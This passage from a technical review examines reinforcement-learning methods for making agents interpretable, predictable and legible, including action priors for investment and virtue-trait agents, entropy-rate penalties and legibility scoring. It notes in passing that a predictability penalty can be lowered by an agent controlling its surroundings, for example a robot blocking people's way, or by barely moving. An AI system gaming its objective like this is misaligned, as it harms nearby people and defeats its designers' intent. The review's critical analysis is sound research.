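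The description of the experiment also has gaps. The reward as printed is the distance to the destination, which would encourage an agent to stay away from it, so Maree and Omlin presumably meant the negative of the distance. But then every extra step reduces the total reward by at least 1 before discounting. A detour of two or more steps would reduce it by more than the 0.80 difference between the per-state penalties for turning left and going straight, and by far more than the averaged penalty for an occasional left turn. An agent that maximised this objective would therefore sometimes turn left. Either the rewards were on a smaller scale than the paper suggests, or training settled on a suboptimal policy.

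The settings are uncertain in other ways too. Maree reprints the three single-agent plots with the prior [0, 0.4, 0.6], which swaps the frequencies of going straight and turning right. The agent observes its distance from the destination in each direction but not which way it is facing, although left and right depend on that. These problems don't refute the method, but they mean the experiment demonstrates it rather than tests it.

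### Investors with personalities

Maree works partly at a Norwegian bank, and the method's main application is investment advice. Maree starts from the premise that people's spending reflects their personality and that their investments should suit it. He trained one agent for each of the five traits psychologists often use to describe personality: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Every month, each agent divides a fixed sum among savings accounts, property, stocks, luxury items such as art, and extra mortgage repayments. Its reward is the monthly return on the portfolio.

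The priors came from a panel of experts, who rated how strongly each personality trait goes with properties such as low risk or high returns, and how well each type of investment provides those properties. Multiplying the two sets of ratings gave a score for every pair of trait and investment. Maree set negative scores to zero and scaled the rest to form a prior. For conscientiousness, the prior was 65% mortgage repayments, 28% property and 7% savings. For openness, it was 84% stocks and 16% luxury items, and for extraversion, 100% stocks.

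The agents trained on market prices from 1994 to 2021, and the plots of their behaviour cover the same years. Each agent bought only investments that its prior allowed. Maree infers from this that the method prohibits undesired actions as well as encouraging desired ones, but the penalty only discourages the undesired ones. The extraversion agent put everything into stocks, which was also the most profitable strategy in that period. An agent that ignored the prior and sought only returns would have done the same, so this behaviour reveals little about the prior's effect.

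The conscientiousness agent's prior describes a mixture of 65, 28 and 7%, but the agent first put all its money into property and later switched to mortgage repayments. Its choices in a typical month look nothing like the prior, so a customer who read the prior as a description of next month's advice would be misled. A penalty on the average permits this pattern, while a strong per-state penalty would discourage it.

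Real customers have several traits at once, so Maree also trained agents that combine the five investors. The system estimates a customer's profile from six years of bank transactions and uses it as a second prior, over the weights given to each investor. Maree gives four example customers. Customer A, whose profile was fairly even, never had more than 60% of a month's money going into stocks, while customer D, who scored low on neuroticism, reached 90%.

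The four combined strategies earned between 21 and 24 million kroner from total payments of 3.36 million and a mortgaged property worth 2 million. Putting everything into stocks would have earned 27.7 million. Maree calls the results close to this optimum, though they are 13 to 24% below it. That shortfall may be reasonable for a cautious customer who wants lower risk. However, the combining agents maximised a "satisfaction index", which multiplies a customer's holdings by the experts' scores for that customer's personality. The index measures agreement with the experts' theory, not whether any customer was satisfied.

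### Explaining the investors afterwards

The priors did not account for all of the agents' behaviour. Some of the investing agents took less risk as the portfolio matured, as conventional advice recommends, although this was not part of the objective. In *Symbolic Explanation of Affinity-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents with Markov Models*, Maree and Omlin (2022) acknowledge that the agents were interpretable in their sense of the word but still lacked a symbolic explanation. They returned to post-hoc analysis to provide one.

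Maree and Omlin sorted the agents' observations into 168 possible states by combining three levels of one market indicator, two levels of another, and 28 years of portfolio age. Only 102 of these states occurred. For each agent, they counted how often one state followed another and how often the agent took each action in each state. These counts gave a Markov model, a table of probabilities for the next state and the action given the current state.

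Given only the first state, the models reproduce the agents' investments with what Maree and Omlin call high fidelity. Their evidence is a set of side-by-side plots, and they don't report how often the models and agents agree. The models also reproduce the same period Maree and Omlin used to estimate them. With 102 states for 336 months, each state covers little more than three months on average, so a close match is unsurprising.

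Maree and Omlin varied the categories and found that the age of the portfolio mattered more than the market indicators, which the priors did not suggest. The investors that change their strategy follow something like a timetable. Maree and Omlin consider this reassuring, because agents that depend little on the market should be less affected by unfamiliar conditions. It could equally be a weakness, because an agent that learned its timetable from 28 years in which stocks rose strongly may keep following it in decades when they don't.

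### When a mixture keeps its traits

Maree's combined investors depend on the idea that a person who understands the parts also understands the whole. The combined policy is a weighted sum:

π*(a | s) = ω₁π₁(a | s) + ω₂π₂(a | s) + …

The weights ω add up to 1, and s is the current state. Maree supports the idea with Kolmogorov and Arnold's theorem that any continuous function of several variables can be built from functions of one variable. But that theorem is about which functions exist, so it doesn't imply that a combination of two policies will show the traits of both.

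Whether a trait survives mixing depends on whether it holds in every state or only on average. If neither of two agents would turn left in any state, a mixture of them won't either, because a weighted sum of zeros is zero. Similarly, if both agents turn left with a probability of at most 2% in every state, so does the mixture.

Averages are less robust, because an agent's average covers only the states it visits. For example, one warehouse robot might always take the east aisle and never turn left there, though it would turn left at every opportunity in the west aisle. A second robot behaves the same way with the aisles swapped. Neither robot ever turns left. But if a controller tosses a coin at every step to decide which robot's policy to follow, half of the decisions in either aisle come from the policy that turns left there, so the combined agent turns left half the time.

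If the controller tossed the coin only once, at the start of each trip, the mixture would never turn left, because it would follow one policy for the whole trip and stay in the states that policy normally visits. More generally, the mixture's average frequencies would be the weighted average of its component policies' frequencies, if longer trips count for more. Mixing the policies step by step gives this result only if the agents' choices don't change which states they meet.

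That condition roughly holds for the investors. Maree notes that buying and selling do not affect market prices, and the portfolio ages by a month whatever the agent does, so all five investors see the same states. Money can also be divided, so a mixture of two investors can buy some of what each recommends, whereas a robot can't turn 40% left and 60% right. If each investor matched its prior on average and each customer's weights matched their profile, about 41% of customer A's money and 57% of customer D's would go into stocks over the whole period. If the weights change over time, the average also depends on which months each investor dominates.

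By contrast, the actions of a van on a road network, or of any robot that moves, affect which situations it meets next. Maree suggests combining a safe driver that prefers right turns with an efficient one whose prior is [0.1, 0.8, 0.1]. With equal weights, the two priors average to [0.05, 0.6, 0.35], but the mixed driver may reach junctions that neither driver met in training, where its action frequencies could be anything. Switching between whole policies, for example by driving safely in the rush hour and efficiently at other times, reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because one driver may hand over in a place where the other has never been.

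Penalising changes in a single policy's actions can also fail to control which states the agent visits. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) examines penalties that keep a trained policy's action probabilities close to those of a base policy when the training reward is an imperfect stand-in for the true one. It proves that no penalty in a broad family, which includes the KL divergence, can guarantee an improvement in true reward. The counterexample uses a state that the agent leaves only by taking a certain action. Suppose the base policy takes that action with a probability of 1% per step, and the trained policy 0.1%. The squared difference between these probabilities is less than 0.0001, but the average stay rises from 100 steps to 1,000. *Correlated Proxies* recommends penalising changes in how often the agent visits each state instead.

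### Honesty as an action frequency

Some researchers have used affinities to represent moral character. In *Towards Artificial Virtuous Agents*, Vishwanath, Bøhn and colleagues (2022) draw on virtue ethics, which treats being good as a matter of character more than of following rules or calculating consequences. They suggest training agents in role-playing games that contain moral dilemmas. Their example is *Papers, Please*, in which the player is an immigration officer who checks documents, supports a family on a small salary and is sometimes offered bribes. A prior could steer the agent towards favouring honesty 95% of the time and loyalty 5% of the time, and people could then call the resulting agent honest.

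Vishwanath and Omlin built a simplified version of the game, and recall in *Fog of Love* (2026) that the penalty steered the agent towards refusing bribes and towards feeding its family whenever possible. Ghasemi and Crowley review the experiment in *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning* (2025). They report that the agent chose the honest action more often as λ increased, and that the action's frequency approached its value in the prior when λ was large. This happened at various probabilities of arrest.

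Suppose the officer can only accept or refuse a bribe, accepting brings g more in return, and the prior probability of refusing is 0.95. With a penalty on this one state, the best probability of refusing is 0.95 − g/(2λ). If g is 1, the officer refuses 45% of bribes at λ = 1, 85% at λ = 5 and 94% at λ = 50. If g doubles to 2, refusals at λ = 5 drop to 75%. Most people would hesitate to call this kind of honesty a virtue, since an honest person is supposed to refuse larger bribes as well.

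Vishwanath and Omlin acknowledge that the game had only one dilemma and few actions. Their next experiment used a version of the board game *Fog of Love*, in which two players are in a relationship. Each has private goals, such as reaching a certain level of gentleness or discipline, and both need 30 points of satisfaction with the relationship. An episode has 100 scenes. In each scene, both players choose one of three randomly generated options, which can raise or lower their scores, and their satisfaction also depends on whether they choose the same one. A player is rewarded for progress towards their goals.

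Vishwanath and Omlin first tried fixed priors, for example [0.6, 0.2, 0.2] for a player that favours option 1, and then priors that depend on the state. If a player favours gentleness and has not yet reached its goal, the program looks for an option that moves gentleness in the right direction and gives it a probability of 0.6. Otherwise it applies no preference. The table gives some of the averages. Goal error is the total distance by which players missed the goals they failed to reach, so lower is better.

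| Prior | Goals reached | Goal error | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 77.7 | 29.7 |
| Even across the three options | 57% | 26.4 | 34.8 |
| One player favours option 3, the other option 1 | 49% | 34.3 | 44.8 |
| Both favour option 1 | 68% | 15.7 | 15.1 |
| Both favour gentleness | 63% | 30.5 | 31.5 |
| Both favour satisfaction | 65% | 13.1 | −8.0 |

The even prior expresses no trait, yet it accounts for much of the improvement over agents without a penalty. Players with a preference for gentleness reached only slightly more of their goals than players with the even prior, and missed the rest by a wider margin. The trait's effect is visible when goals are counted for a single virtue. Players without a prior reached their goal for any given virtue about half the time, while those with a prior for that virtue reached it in 98 or 99% of cases.

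The results for the fixed priors come largely from coordination. The game generates the options at random, so a preference for option 1 has no moral content. But two players who both follow the prior [0.6, 0.2, 0.2] choose the same option 44% of the time, compared with 33% for players who choose evenly and 28% for players who favour different options. Satisfaction rises when choices match, and players without a prior almost never raised it to 30.

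State-dependent priors also make the original method more complicated. To predict a gentle player's actions, a person needs to know the player's goal, its current score, the three options and the rule that connects them. That description is more useful than a fixed list of frequencies, and the rule is short in this game. In a richer setting, someone would have to write a rule for every situation that matters, work that the fixed prior was meant to avoid.

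When one player had preferences for all six virtues, these preferences sometimes conflicted, because an option can help one virtue and harm another. That player still reached 98% of its favoured goals in one pairing, but only 86% in the pairing with the roles swapped.

### Whether the penalty can do harm

*Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Affinity for Personalized Prosperity Management* (2022), which presents the investment agents, states that policy regularisation is "helpful and never detrimental to convergence". Maree's dissertation makes the stronger claim that it is guaranteed to have no adverse effects. Both rely on earlier research into regularisation meant to improve learning, mostly with entropy or KL penalties.

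Some evidence supports the "helpful" part. Before using affinities, Maree had trained portfolio agents by ordinary means and found that training often stalled. Maree suspects this is because an agent's trades don't affect prices, so the algorithm gets only a weak signal about which changes to the policy would help. A penalty that depends directly on the agent's actions provides a clearer signal. The even prior in *Fog of Love* improved every measure, which is consistent with this explanation.

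But training can converge on a policy that earns less than one trained without the penalty, and it will if the prior conflicts with the reward and λ is large. The investors gave up at least 13% of the best possible return. In *Fog of Love*, the three pairs that favoured the same option earned between 15.1 and 31.7, and two of them earned less than players without a prior. The pair that favoured satisfaction reached that goal 95% of the time, up from 8%, but its reward fell from 29.7 to −8.0. Vishwanath and Omlin don't regard this as poor play, since the players chose the relationship over reward as intended. That is reasonable, but designers still need to decide whether the trait is worth the lost reward.

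Ghasemi and Crowley object that the outcome is sensitive to the combination of λ and the prior, and that both are hard to choose in complicated tasks. The later experiment supports this. Preferences for individual virtues worked with λ = 5, but the preference for satisfaction needed λ = 1,000 in the same game. When Vishwanath and Omlin varied λ between 0.001 and 100,000, the share of goals reached peaked near 0.1 and again near 1,000, while reward declined steadily. A designer who tried only values around 0.1 might have stopped there and missed the cooperative players.

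Ghasemi and Crowley also criticise the *Papers, Please* experiment for using a single agent in a very simple world where the experimenters set the chance of arrest. Their second criticism is that it doesn't report how much of one value the agent gives up for another. The *Fog of Love* experiment addresses the first criticism by adding a second player. On the second, Vishwanath and Omlin report rewards alongside goals reached, but leave preferences that combine cooperation with personal goals to future work.

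Ghasemi and Crowley nevertheless include affinities in their own plan for virtuous agents. They see λ as controlling the trade-off between competence at the task and moral conformity, and want researchers to measure how much each setting reduces reward and lengthens training. They hope that a well-chosen prior will help a trait persist when incentives or partners change. The bribery calculation gives some reason to doubt this, because if training continues, the agent becomes less honest as soon as the bribe grows. If training has stopped, the penalty no longer affects the agent, and its behaviour in unfamiliar states depends on how the network generalises. Ghasemi and Crowley also suggest changing λ on a schedule and penalising only some actions, but no experiments have tested these proposals yet.

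## Training an agent to be predictable

People who know a robot's prior over actions know how often it turns, but not when. Someone who works beside the robot would rather know where it will be in a few seconds. Ordinary training doesn't reward the agent for being predictable, and many algorithms reward random actions because they help the agent explore. In *Predictable Reinforcement Learning Dynamics through Entropy Rate Minimization*, Jarne Ornia, Delimpaltadakis and colleagues (2023; final version 2025) propose penalising an agent for movements that are hard to predict, a method they call Predictability-Aware Reinforcement Learning (PARL).

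### The entropy rate

The *entropy rate* is the average uncertainty about an agent's next state, per step, given its past states. In PARL, the agent maximises

J(π) = expected return − k × h(π)

Here h(π) is the entropy rate of policy π, and k is a number the designers choose. A robot that repeats a fixed loop has an entropy rate of 0, and anyone who watches it for long enough can predict it without error.

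For a given policy, the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current one. The entropy rate is therefore the average, over the states the agent visits, of the *local entropy*

l(x) = −Σ P_π(x, y) log₂ P_π(x, y)

where P_π(x, y) is the probability that the agent moves from state x to state y. Local entropy is awkward to use as a penalty. It depends on the policy's probabilities for every action, whereas standard algorithms need a cost that depends only on the state and the action taken. Jarne Ornia and colleagues replace it with a surrogate:

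s(x, u) = −Σ P(x, u, y) log₂ P(x, u, y)

P(x, u, y) is the probability of reaching state y after taking action u in state x. The surrogate measures how uncertain the next state is for someone who already knows the action.

A robot that carries boxes from a shelf to a packing table shows the difference. It has two states, at the shelf and at the table. At the shelf, it can take one box, take two or wait. If it takes one, it always reaches the table on the next step. If it takes two, it reaches the table half the time, and otherwise drops the boxes and stays at the shelf. It always goes straight back to the shelf from the table.

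| Policy at the shelf | Boxes delivered per step | Entropy rate (bits) | Average surrogate (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always take one box | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Always take two boxes | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Toss a coin: take one box or wait | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0 |

With two boxes, the robot needs two attempts on average plus one step back, so it spends two thirds of its steps at the shelf. Each attempt has a 50% chance of success, which gives 1 bit of entropy, and the step back is certain, so the entropy rate is 2/3 × 1, or 0.67 bits per step. If the designers subtract k times the entropy rate from the boxes delivered per step, carrying two boxes scores 0.67 × (1 − k) and carrying one scores 0.50, so training favours single boxes once k exceeds 0.25.

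The coin-tossing robot moves between shelf and table in the same pattern, so its entropy rate is also 0.67 bits. Its surrogate is 0, because the outcomes of taking one box and of waiting are both certain.

Jarne Ornia and colleagues prove that the average surrogate is never higher than the entropy rate, and that the two are equal for deterministic policies. By a standard result, some deterministic policy achieves the lowest possible average surrogate. If π̂ is such a policy, π is any other policy and s̄ is the average surrogate, then

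h(π̂) = s̄(π̂) ≤ s̄(π) ≤ h(π)

The equality holds because π̂ is deterministic. The first inequality holds because π̂ minimises the surrogate, and the second because the surrogate never exceeds the entropy rate. So π̂ also has the lowest possible entropy rate. The same argument works with reward included, as long as the policy with the best combined score is deterministic. The argument doesn't cover the coin-tossing robot, which minimises the surrogate but isn't deterministic.

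### The algorithm

PARL can extend most algorithms that adjust a policy's parameters step by step. The basic version repeats five steps:

1. The agent acts for a while and stores each state, action and next state.
2. The algorithm trains a neural network, the model, to predict the next state from the current state and action.
3. It estimates the surrogate at each step from the logarithm of the model's squared prediction error, assuming that outcomes scatter around the prediction in a bell curve. The average over all steps is its estimate of the entropy rate.
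4. It updates two value functions. One estimates future reward as usual, and the other estimates how far the surrogate will lie above or below its average from this point on.
5. It moves the policy's parameters in the direction that raises the return, minus k times the direction that raises the average surrogate.

The second value function takes later penalties into account, unlike the critic in Maree and Omlin's method. An agent trained with PARL can learn to take a road because the traffic further along is easier to predict.

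This works only if the model is accurate. If its probabilities are off by 1% on a 25-cell grid, the surrogate can be wrong by roughly 0.1 bits. Jarne Ornia and colleagues prove that training then settles near a local optimum, but the proof assumes a linear second value function. They also acknowledge that training several interdependent models at once is difficult in practice.

They also changed the penalty from the logarithm of the squared error to the squared error itself, because large negative logarithms made training unstable. They reasoned that whatever lowers one lowers the other, which is true of a single step but not of an average. For example, squared errors of 0.01 and 3 have a higher average than 1 and 1, but a lower average logarithm. The squared error penalizes rare large errors more, which may be an advantage around people, but it is not the quantity in the theorem.

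The effect of k also depends on the discount factor γ, because the return is a sum over many steps and the entropy rate is an average per step. A steady reward of 1 per step adds up to 10 when γ is 0.9 and to 100 when it is 0.99, so the same k has a tenth of the weight relative to the return in the second case. Jarne Ornia and colleagues note that the two parts fit together more naturally if the agent maximises its average reward.

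### What the agents gave up

The penalty had the intended effect in two small grid tasks. In one, the agent can cross a slippery area, where it has a 35% chance of spinning in a random direction, or go around it. In the other, the agent can flip a switch that stops the moving obstacles, but doing so slightly reduces its reward. Agents trained with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a standard algorithm, crossed the slippery area and left the obstacles moving. Agents trained with a version of PPO that includes the penalty consistently went around the slippery area and stopped the obstacles.

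The switch also shows that the penalty covers everything the agent observes, so an agent can reduce it by controlling its surroundings as well as its own movements. Stopping an obstacle is harmless, but a robot might also find that people are easier to predict when it blocks their way.

In harder tasks, simulated robots learned to run in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. The researchers trained ten agents for each setting and ran each for 50 episodes. A small penalty did little harm to reward. For a two-legged walker, k = 0.05 lowered the estimated entropy rate from 0.74 to −0.16, and the average reward rose from 3,145 to 3,414, a difference well within the spread between runs. (Entropy can be negative for continuous quantities such as joint angles.) A simulated cheetah earned its highest reward, 5,687, at k = 0.25, compared with 5,192 without the penalty.

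At k = 0.5, the cheetah lost 14% of its reward, the walker 61% and a four-legged "ant" 60%. The ant's episodes grew longer, from 808 steps to 986, but its reward per step fell from about 3.7 to 1.2. Since this task gives a reward of 1 per step for staying healthy, the ant was probably making little progress. The researchers' plots show its body staying within a tiny range of heights and angles. The ant seems to have become predictable by hardly moving, which few designers would want.

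A version built on SAC (soft actor-critic), an algorithm that rewards random actions to encourage exploration, did better. At k = 1, its ant earned a reward of 6,173 with an entropy rate of −0.70. But the comparison doesn't include an ordinary SAC agent, so it doesn't show how much the penalty reduced the reward.

### Slower on the highway, faster on the roundabout

In the driving experiments, the agent earns reward for maintaining a desired speed and loses reward for collisions. The other cars follow their own policies. The table shows averages for PPO with and without the penalty.

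| Task and setting | Reward | Episode length | Speed | Entropy rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway, PPO | 18.88 | 24.41 | 5.62 | −0.88 |
| Highway, k = 0.1 | 21.05 | 28.56 | 5.11 | −1.43 |
| Highway, k = 1 | 20.89 | 29.61 | 5.05 | −1.51 |
| Roundabout, PPO | 29.26 | 32.92 | 2.80 | −0.23 |
| Roundabout, k = 0.1 | 28.86 | 32.98 | 2.65 | −0.28 |
| Roundabout, k = 0.5 | 17.99 | 23.45 | 3.75 | −2.13 |
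| Roundabout, k = 1 | 16.83 | 22.05 | 3.79 | −2.21 |

On the highway, the penalised agents slowed down and stopped overtaking. The entropy rates are average logarithms of squared prediction errors, so the drop from −0.88 to −1.51 means the typical squared error fell by about 47%. Most of the change had already happened at k = 0.1. The agent drove 10% slower, and its reward per step fell from about 0.77 to 0.71. Its total reward still rose because its episodes lasted longer. In this simulator a crash ends the episode early, so the slower agent probably crashed less often.

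Jarne Ornia and colleagues call this arguably a more predictable way to drive, which seems fair. But training for predictability doesn't always make the agent drive slowly. On the roundabout, at k = 1, it drove 35% faster than the PPO agent and kept its speed almost constant. The researchers explain that the roundabout is the main source of complexity, so the agent gets through it as fast as it can. Its reward fell by 42% and its episodes became a third shorter, which suggests more crashes, although the table doesn't include crash counts.

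Both behaviours reduce the prediction error, but a designer who had seen only the highway results would not have expected the second. Designers using an action prior specify the behaviour they want and can check for it, whereas those using an entropy penalty specify a measurement and have to run the agent to find out what behaviour results. The researchers recommend adjusting k only after the rest of the system works, until the agent behaves as desired, which still requires someone to decide what behaviour they want.

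### When every action has a certain outcome

In a deterministic environment, the surrogate is 0 for every policy. The warehouse robot could choose at random among its 15 shortest routes on every trip, creating log₂ 15, or 3.9 bits, of uncertainty per trip, and receive no penalty. Jarne Ornia and colleagues note this property and see an advantage in it, because the penalty doesn't directly discourage exploration. Their theorem doesn't guarantee predictability here, since every policy minimises the surrogate but only the deterministic ones are sure to minimise the entropy rate. Designers can solve the problem after training by making the agent always take its most probable action.

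The MuJoCo results need a different interpretation for the same reason. The simulator computes the next state exactly from the current state and action, so a perfect model would make no errors however the robot moved. The penalty therefore measured how hard the movements were for a neural network to learn. Smooth, repetitive movements are probably easier, but the score also depends on the network and its training. Because the model receives the action as well as the state, the reported entropy rates exclude uncertainty about which action the agent will choose.

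### Compressible actions and limited information

An earlier method penalises irregular sequences of actions, so it can work even where every outcome is certain. In *Reinforcement Learning with Simple Sequence Priors*, Saanum, Éltető and colleagues (2023) trained agents whose actions a computer can compress. Their LZ-SAC agent receives a penalty for the length that each new action adds to a compressed record of its recent actions. A regular pattern such as up, left, up, left adds less length than an irregular one. Their SPAC agent replaces the compression program with a neural network that learns to predict each action from those before it.

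In eight simulated movement tasks, LZ-SAC learned at least as fast as SAC and often ended with a higher return. SPAC's movements were more regular, with some joints held still and others switched between two extremes, but its return in the running, walking and hopping tasks was only about 75% of LZ-SAC's.

SPAC's penalty for an action a in state s is α[log π(a | s) − log φ(a | recent actions)], where φ is the network's prediction and α sets the strength. On average, this equals α times the KL divergence of the policy from the prediction. If the agent chooses between two actions by coin toss at every step and the network predicts 50% for each, the penalty is 0, even though nobody can predict the next action. The penalty only discourages the agent from reacting to its surroundings in ways that can't be predicted from its recent actions.

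Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2021), in *Robust Predictable Control*, had already limited how much information an agent may take from its observations. Their agent compresses each observation into a short internal code and predicts the next code from the current code and action. It pays only for the information it could not predict:

adjusted reward = reward − λ [log φ(z′ | s′) − log m(z′ | z, a)]

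Here z and z′ are the current and next codes, φ(z′ | s′) is the probability of the next code given the actual observation, and m is the agent's prediction. The agent can use less information by predicting better or by staying in situations that are easy to predict.

In simulated driving, agents with a tight limit overtook fewer cars and left larger gaps, much like PARL's agents on the highway. They used more information when another car was within 15 metres, and could avoid this by staying more than 30 metres behind. Eysenbach and colleagues also prove that if such an agent stopped observing and relied on its own predictions, its expected return would fall by at most R√(C/2), where R is the largest possible return and C is the information used per episode. This bound guarantees nothing once C reaches about 2.9 bits, which an agent using 0.3 bits per observation would exceed after about ten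 observations.

An agent that uses little information about the state can still be unpredictable. If it ignores the state entirely, it may still choose its actions at random, with the same probabilities in every state. In *Policy Complexity, Reaction Time, and Bounded Rationality in Reinforcement Learning*, Wu and Sims (2026) penalised agents on two small grids for departing from their own average action frequencies, which limits how much their actions can depend on the state. Stronger penalties produced simpler policies with lower returns, and these policies varied more between training runs. They attribute this variation to more scattered action choices. When the grid's layout changed, the simpler policies lost less at first but ended with lower returns.

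Two methods from 2025 try to improve on both LZ-SAC and robust predictable control. In *Trajectory Entropy Reinforcement Learning for Predictable and Robust Control*, You, Wang and Liu (2025) argue that LZ-SAC predicts actions badly because it ignores the state, and that limiting state information hurts performance. Their agent earns a bonus when a network can predict its action from the previous action and the states before and after the current one. Unlike SPAC's penalty, this bonus is lower for choosing actions at random when the next state doesn't reveal which action was taken. But the network's task is easier than an onlooker's, because the network is given the next state and can often infer the action from it.

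Over 20 training runs per task, the method had the highest average score on all six movement tasks. A simulated humanoid trained with it scored 479 at walking, compared with 317 with SAC, 53 with robust predictable control and 1 with LZ-SAC. The humanoid's recorded movements also compressed into smaller files. However, the penalties used here were very light. In one walking task, a penalty ten times stronger reduced the file size by only 2%, while one 100 times stronger halved it. You and colleagues don't report the scores for these stronger penalties, and they leave tasks involving people to future work.

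*Maximum Total Correlation Reinforcement Learning* (You, Liu and colleagues, 2025) rewards agents for trajectories in which each part reveals a lot about the rest. It reports movements that are more periodic and compressible than those of earlier methods, and better resistance to noise. The measure, total correlation, is the sum of the uncertainties of the individual steps minus the uncertainty of the whole trajectory. A robot that always drives left scores 0. If it tosses a coin at the start to choose between six moves left and six moves right, its actions score 6 − 1 = 5 bits. The measure therefore favours consistency within a trip but doesn't help people who need to know the direction before the robot sets off.

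### Predictable to a model, predictable to a person

All of these methods measure predictability with a computer program, which may have access to exact joint angles, the agent's chosen action or thousands of past episodes. In *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction*, Pagliarani, Stölzle and colleagues (2026) define predictability by what a person expects. Their measure is the average log probability per step that someone who knows the robot's goal would give to the path it takes. With the sign reversed, it is the person's average surprise, which over many trips splits into two parts:

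average surprise = agent's entropy per step + divergence of its behaviour from the person's expectations

PARL aims to reduce the entropy but does nothing about the divergence. The robot that always takes the same detour because of its protruding arm has an entropy rate of 0. If a visitor gives that detour a probability of 5%, it still causes log₂ 20, or about 4.3 bits, of surprise the first time. The staff learn to expect it after a few days, so a low entropy rate is more useful to people who see the robot regularly.

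Pagliarani and colleagues suggest estimating people's expectations from demonstrations of how they would move in the robot's place. Designers would then lower the estimated probability of any movement that led people to stop or correct the robot. They regard the result as a proxy that still needs checking against how well people anticipate the robot. A robot that scores well may still not reveal its goal to someone who doesn't know it.

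They also warn that one unexplained lunge can outweigh many normal trials. A per-step average hides such events. If a robot lunges at random once in a thousand steps and otherwise never varies, its entropy rate is only about 0.011 bits, far below that of the robot carrying two boxes.

One way to bring the measurement closer to what people would predict is to train the predictor on human behaviour. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human-AI coordination*, had 96 people play a game in which a pedestrian and a car approach the same crossing. Players gained points for passing first, lost some for changing speed and lost many more for colliding. A network trained on their games estimated at each moment whether the pedestrian or the car would pass first, or whether they would collide.

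In the best of the 3,456 rounds, the entropy of this forecast fell quickly, while in rounds that ended in a collision it stayed high until late. In the best rounds, one player typically held a constant speed while the other accelerated through, which made the outcome clear early. If both had been cautious and slowed down, as PARL's highway agents did, neither would have known who was going first.

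Yang and colleagues report that reinforcement learning agents coordinated better when their rewards included this kind of predictability and two other social norms, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of predictability. In a separate test with a language model controlling one player, instructions about predictability alone reduced the estimated risk of collision. However, the estimate came from a network trained on the players' actions, not on what they expected the other player to do.

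## Training an agent to show its goal

*Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) defines a robot's motion as predictable if people who know its goal can anticipate its path, and as legible if people who don't know the goal, such as visitors, can work it out from the path.

Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, turned both definitions into scores that a robot can calculate. They assume that observers expect efficient movement, and they measure inefficiency with a cost C, such as the length of the path. A complete path has a predictability score of exp(−C), so the cheapest path is the most predictable. For an observer who sees only the start of a path and considers all goals equally likely beforehand,

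P(goal | path so far) ∝ exp(−extra cost for that goal)

The extra distance for a goal is the distance already travelled plus the shortest remaining distance to that goal, minus the shortest distance from the start to that goal. The legibility score is the average probability of the true goal along the path, with earlier moments counting for more.

On the warehouse grid, the robot can make its goal legible without taking a longer route. The charger is six moves away whether the robot goes up or left first. If it goes up first, the charger and the loading dock remain equally likely until it turns. If it goes left first, reaching the dock would take two extra moves, so the probability of the charger rises to 88%, or 1/(1 + e⁻²), where 2 is the number of extra moves.

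The two properties conflict when only one path is shortest. Suppose the robot crosses an open hall 10 metres long towards one of two docks on the far side, one metre left and one metre right of the centre line. The straight path to the right-hand dock is 10.05 metres long, and halfway along it an observer gives that dock a probability of only 55%. If the robot swings out to two metres right of the centre line at the halfway point, the observer gives the right-hand dock 68% there, but the path is 10.48 metres long and therefore less predictable.

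In this model, a wider curve always makes the right-hand dock more likely at the halfway point, up to a limit of 88%, however odd the path becomes. Dragan and Srinivasa show that with their cost function, which is based on squared speed, a robot that maximises legibility can become arbitrarily unpredictable.

### How much exaggeration people accept

Dragan and Srinivasa's robots planned their movements from a known cost function instead of learning them. The researchers tested the movements on 432 people recruited online, who watched videos of a moving dot, a two-armed robot called HERB, or a human reaching for one of two objects that stood close together. Some saw a direct reach and others saw a reach that curved away from the wrong object. Participants stopped the video as soon as they thought they knew the goal. On a scale that rewards early correct answers, the curved reaches scored 6.75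 on average and the direct ones 5.73, while random guesses would score about 2.5. The difference between curved and direct reaches was statistically significant but small, accounting for about 2% of the variation in scores.

Other participants drew the path they expected and then rated how well the video matched it. Overall, they rated the direct reach 0.8 points higher on a seven-point scale, but this didn't hold for HERB. The researchers asked five more people how they thought HERB would move, and each described a different path. One expected the robot to avoid knocking over the other object with its large hand, another thought it would move one joint at a time, and a third thought it would grasp the bottle from above. These five people did not judge HERB's paths by the criterion the researchers had assumed.

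In a second experiment, with usable answers from 297 people, the dot followed one of seven paths, each with a higher limit on cost than the last. Legibility improved until the limit reached 40 and then levelled off. The researchers then showed 90 people only the first half of a path. These viewers were more confident and more often correct with a limit of 40 than with the direct path or a limit of 320. With a limit of 320, they were also more inclined to believe that the dot was heading for neither object. Dragan and Srinivasa therefore recommend maximising legibility only among paths below a certain cost, a range they call a trust region.

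### Adjusting a policy that is already trained

Persiani and Hellström apply legibility to reinforcement learning. They call a policy legible if an observer can distinguish it from a set of other candidate policies, so the agent doesn't need a destination. Designers first train all the policies in the usual way. The method then changes which actions the agent chooses, without retraining the policies.

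The observer starts with equal probabilities for all candidates. After seeing action a in state s, the observer applies Bayes' rule:

P(π_true | s, a) = P(a | π_true, s) / Σ P(a | π, s)

Here π_true is the policy the agent is following, and the sum covers all the candidates. Ideally, the observer would give π_true a probability of 1. The cross-entropy between that ideal and the observer's actual belief is −log P(π_true | s, a), which is 0 when the observer is certain and grows as the true policy becomes less likely. Subtracting α times this amount from the ordinary value gives the legible value:

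Q_leg(s, a) = Q(s, a) + α log P(π_true | s, a)

Suppose the true policy takes actions A and B with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, and a single rival policy takes them with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1. After A, the observer's belief in the true policy is 0.6/(0.6 + 0.9) = 0.4. After B, it is 0.4/(0.4 + 0.1) = 0.8. With natural logarithms, the legibility term is α(log 0.8 − log 0.4) = 0.693α higher for B than for A. The agent therefore chooses B if B's ordinary Q value is less than 0.693α below A's. If the action probabilities are proportional to exp(Q), a common choice, B's Q value is log(0.6/0.4) = 0.405 below A's, so the agent chooses B once α exceeds 0.585.

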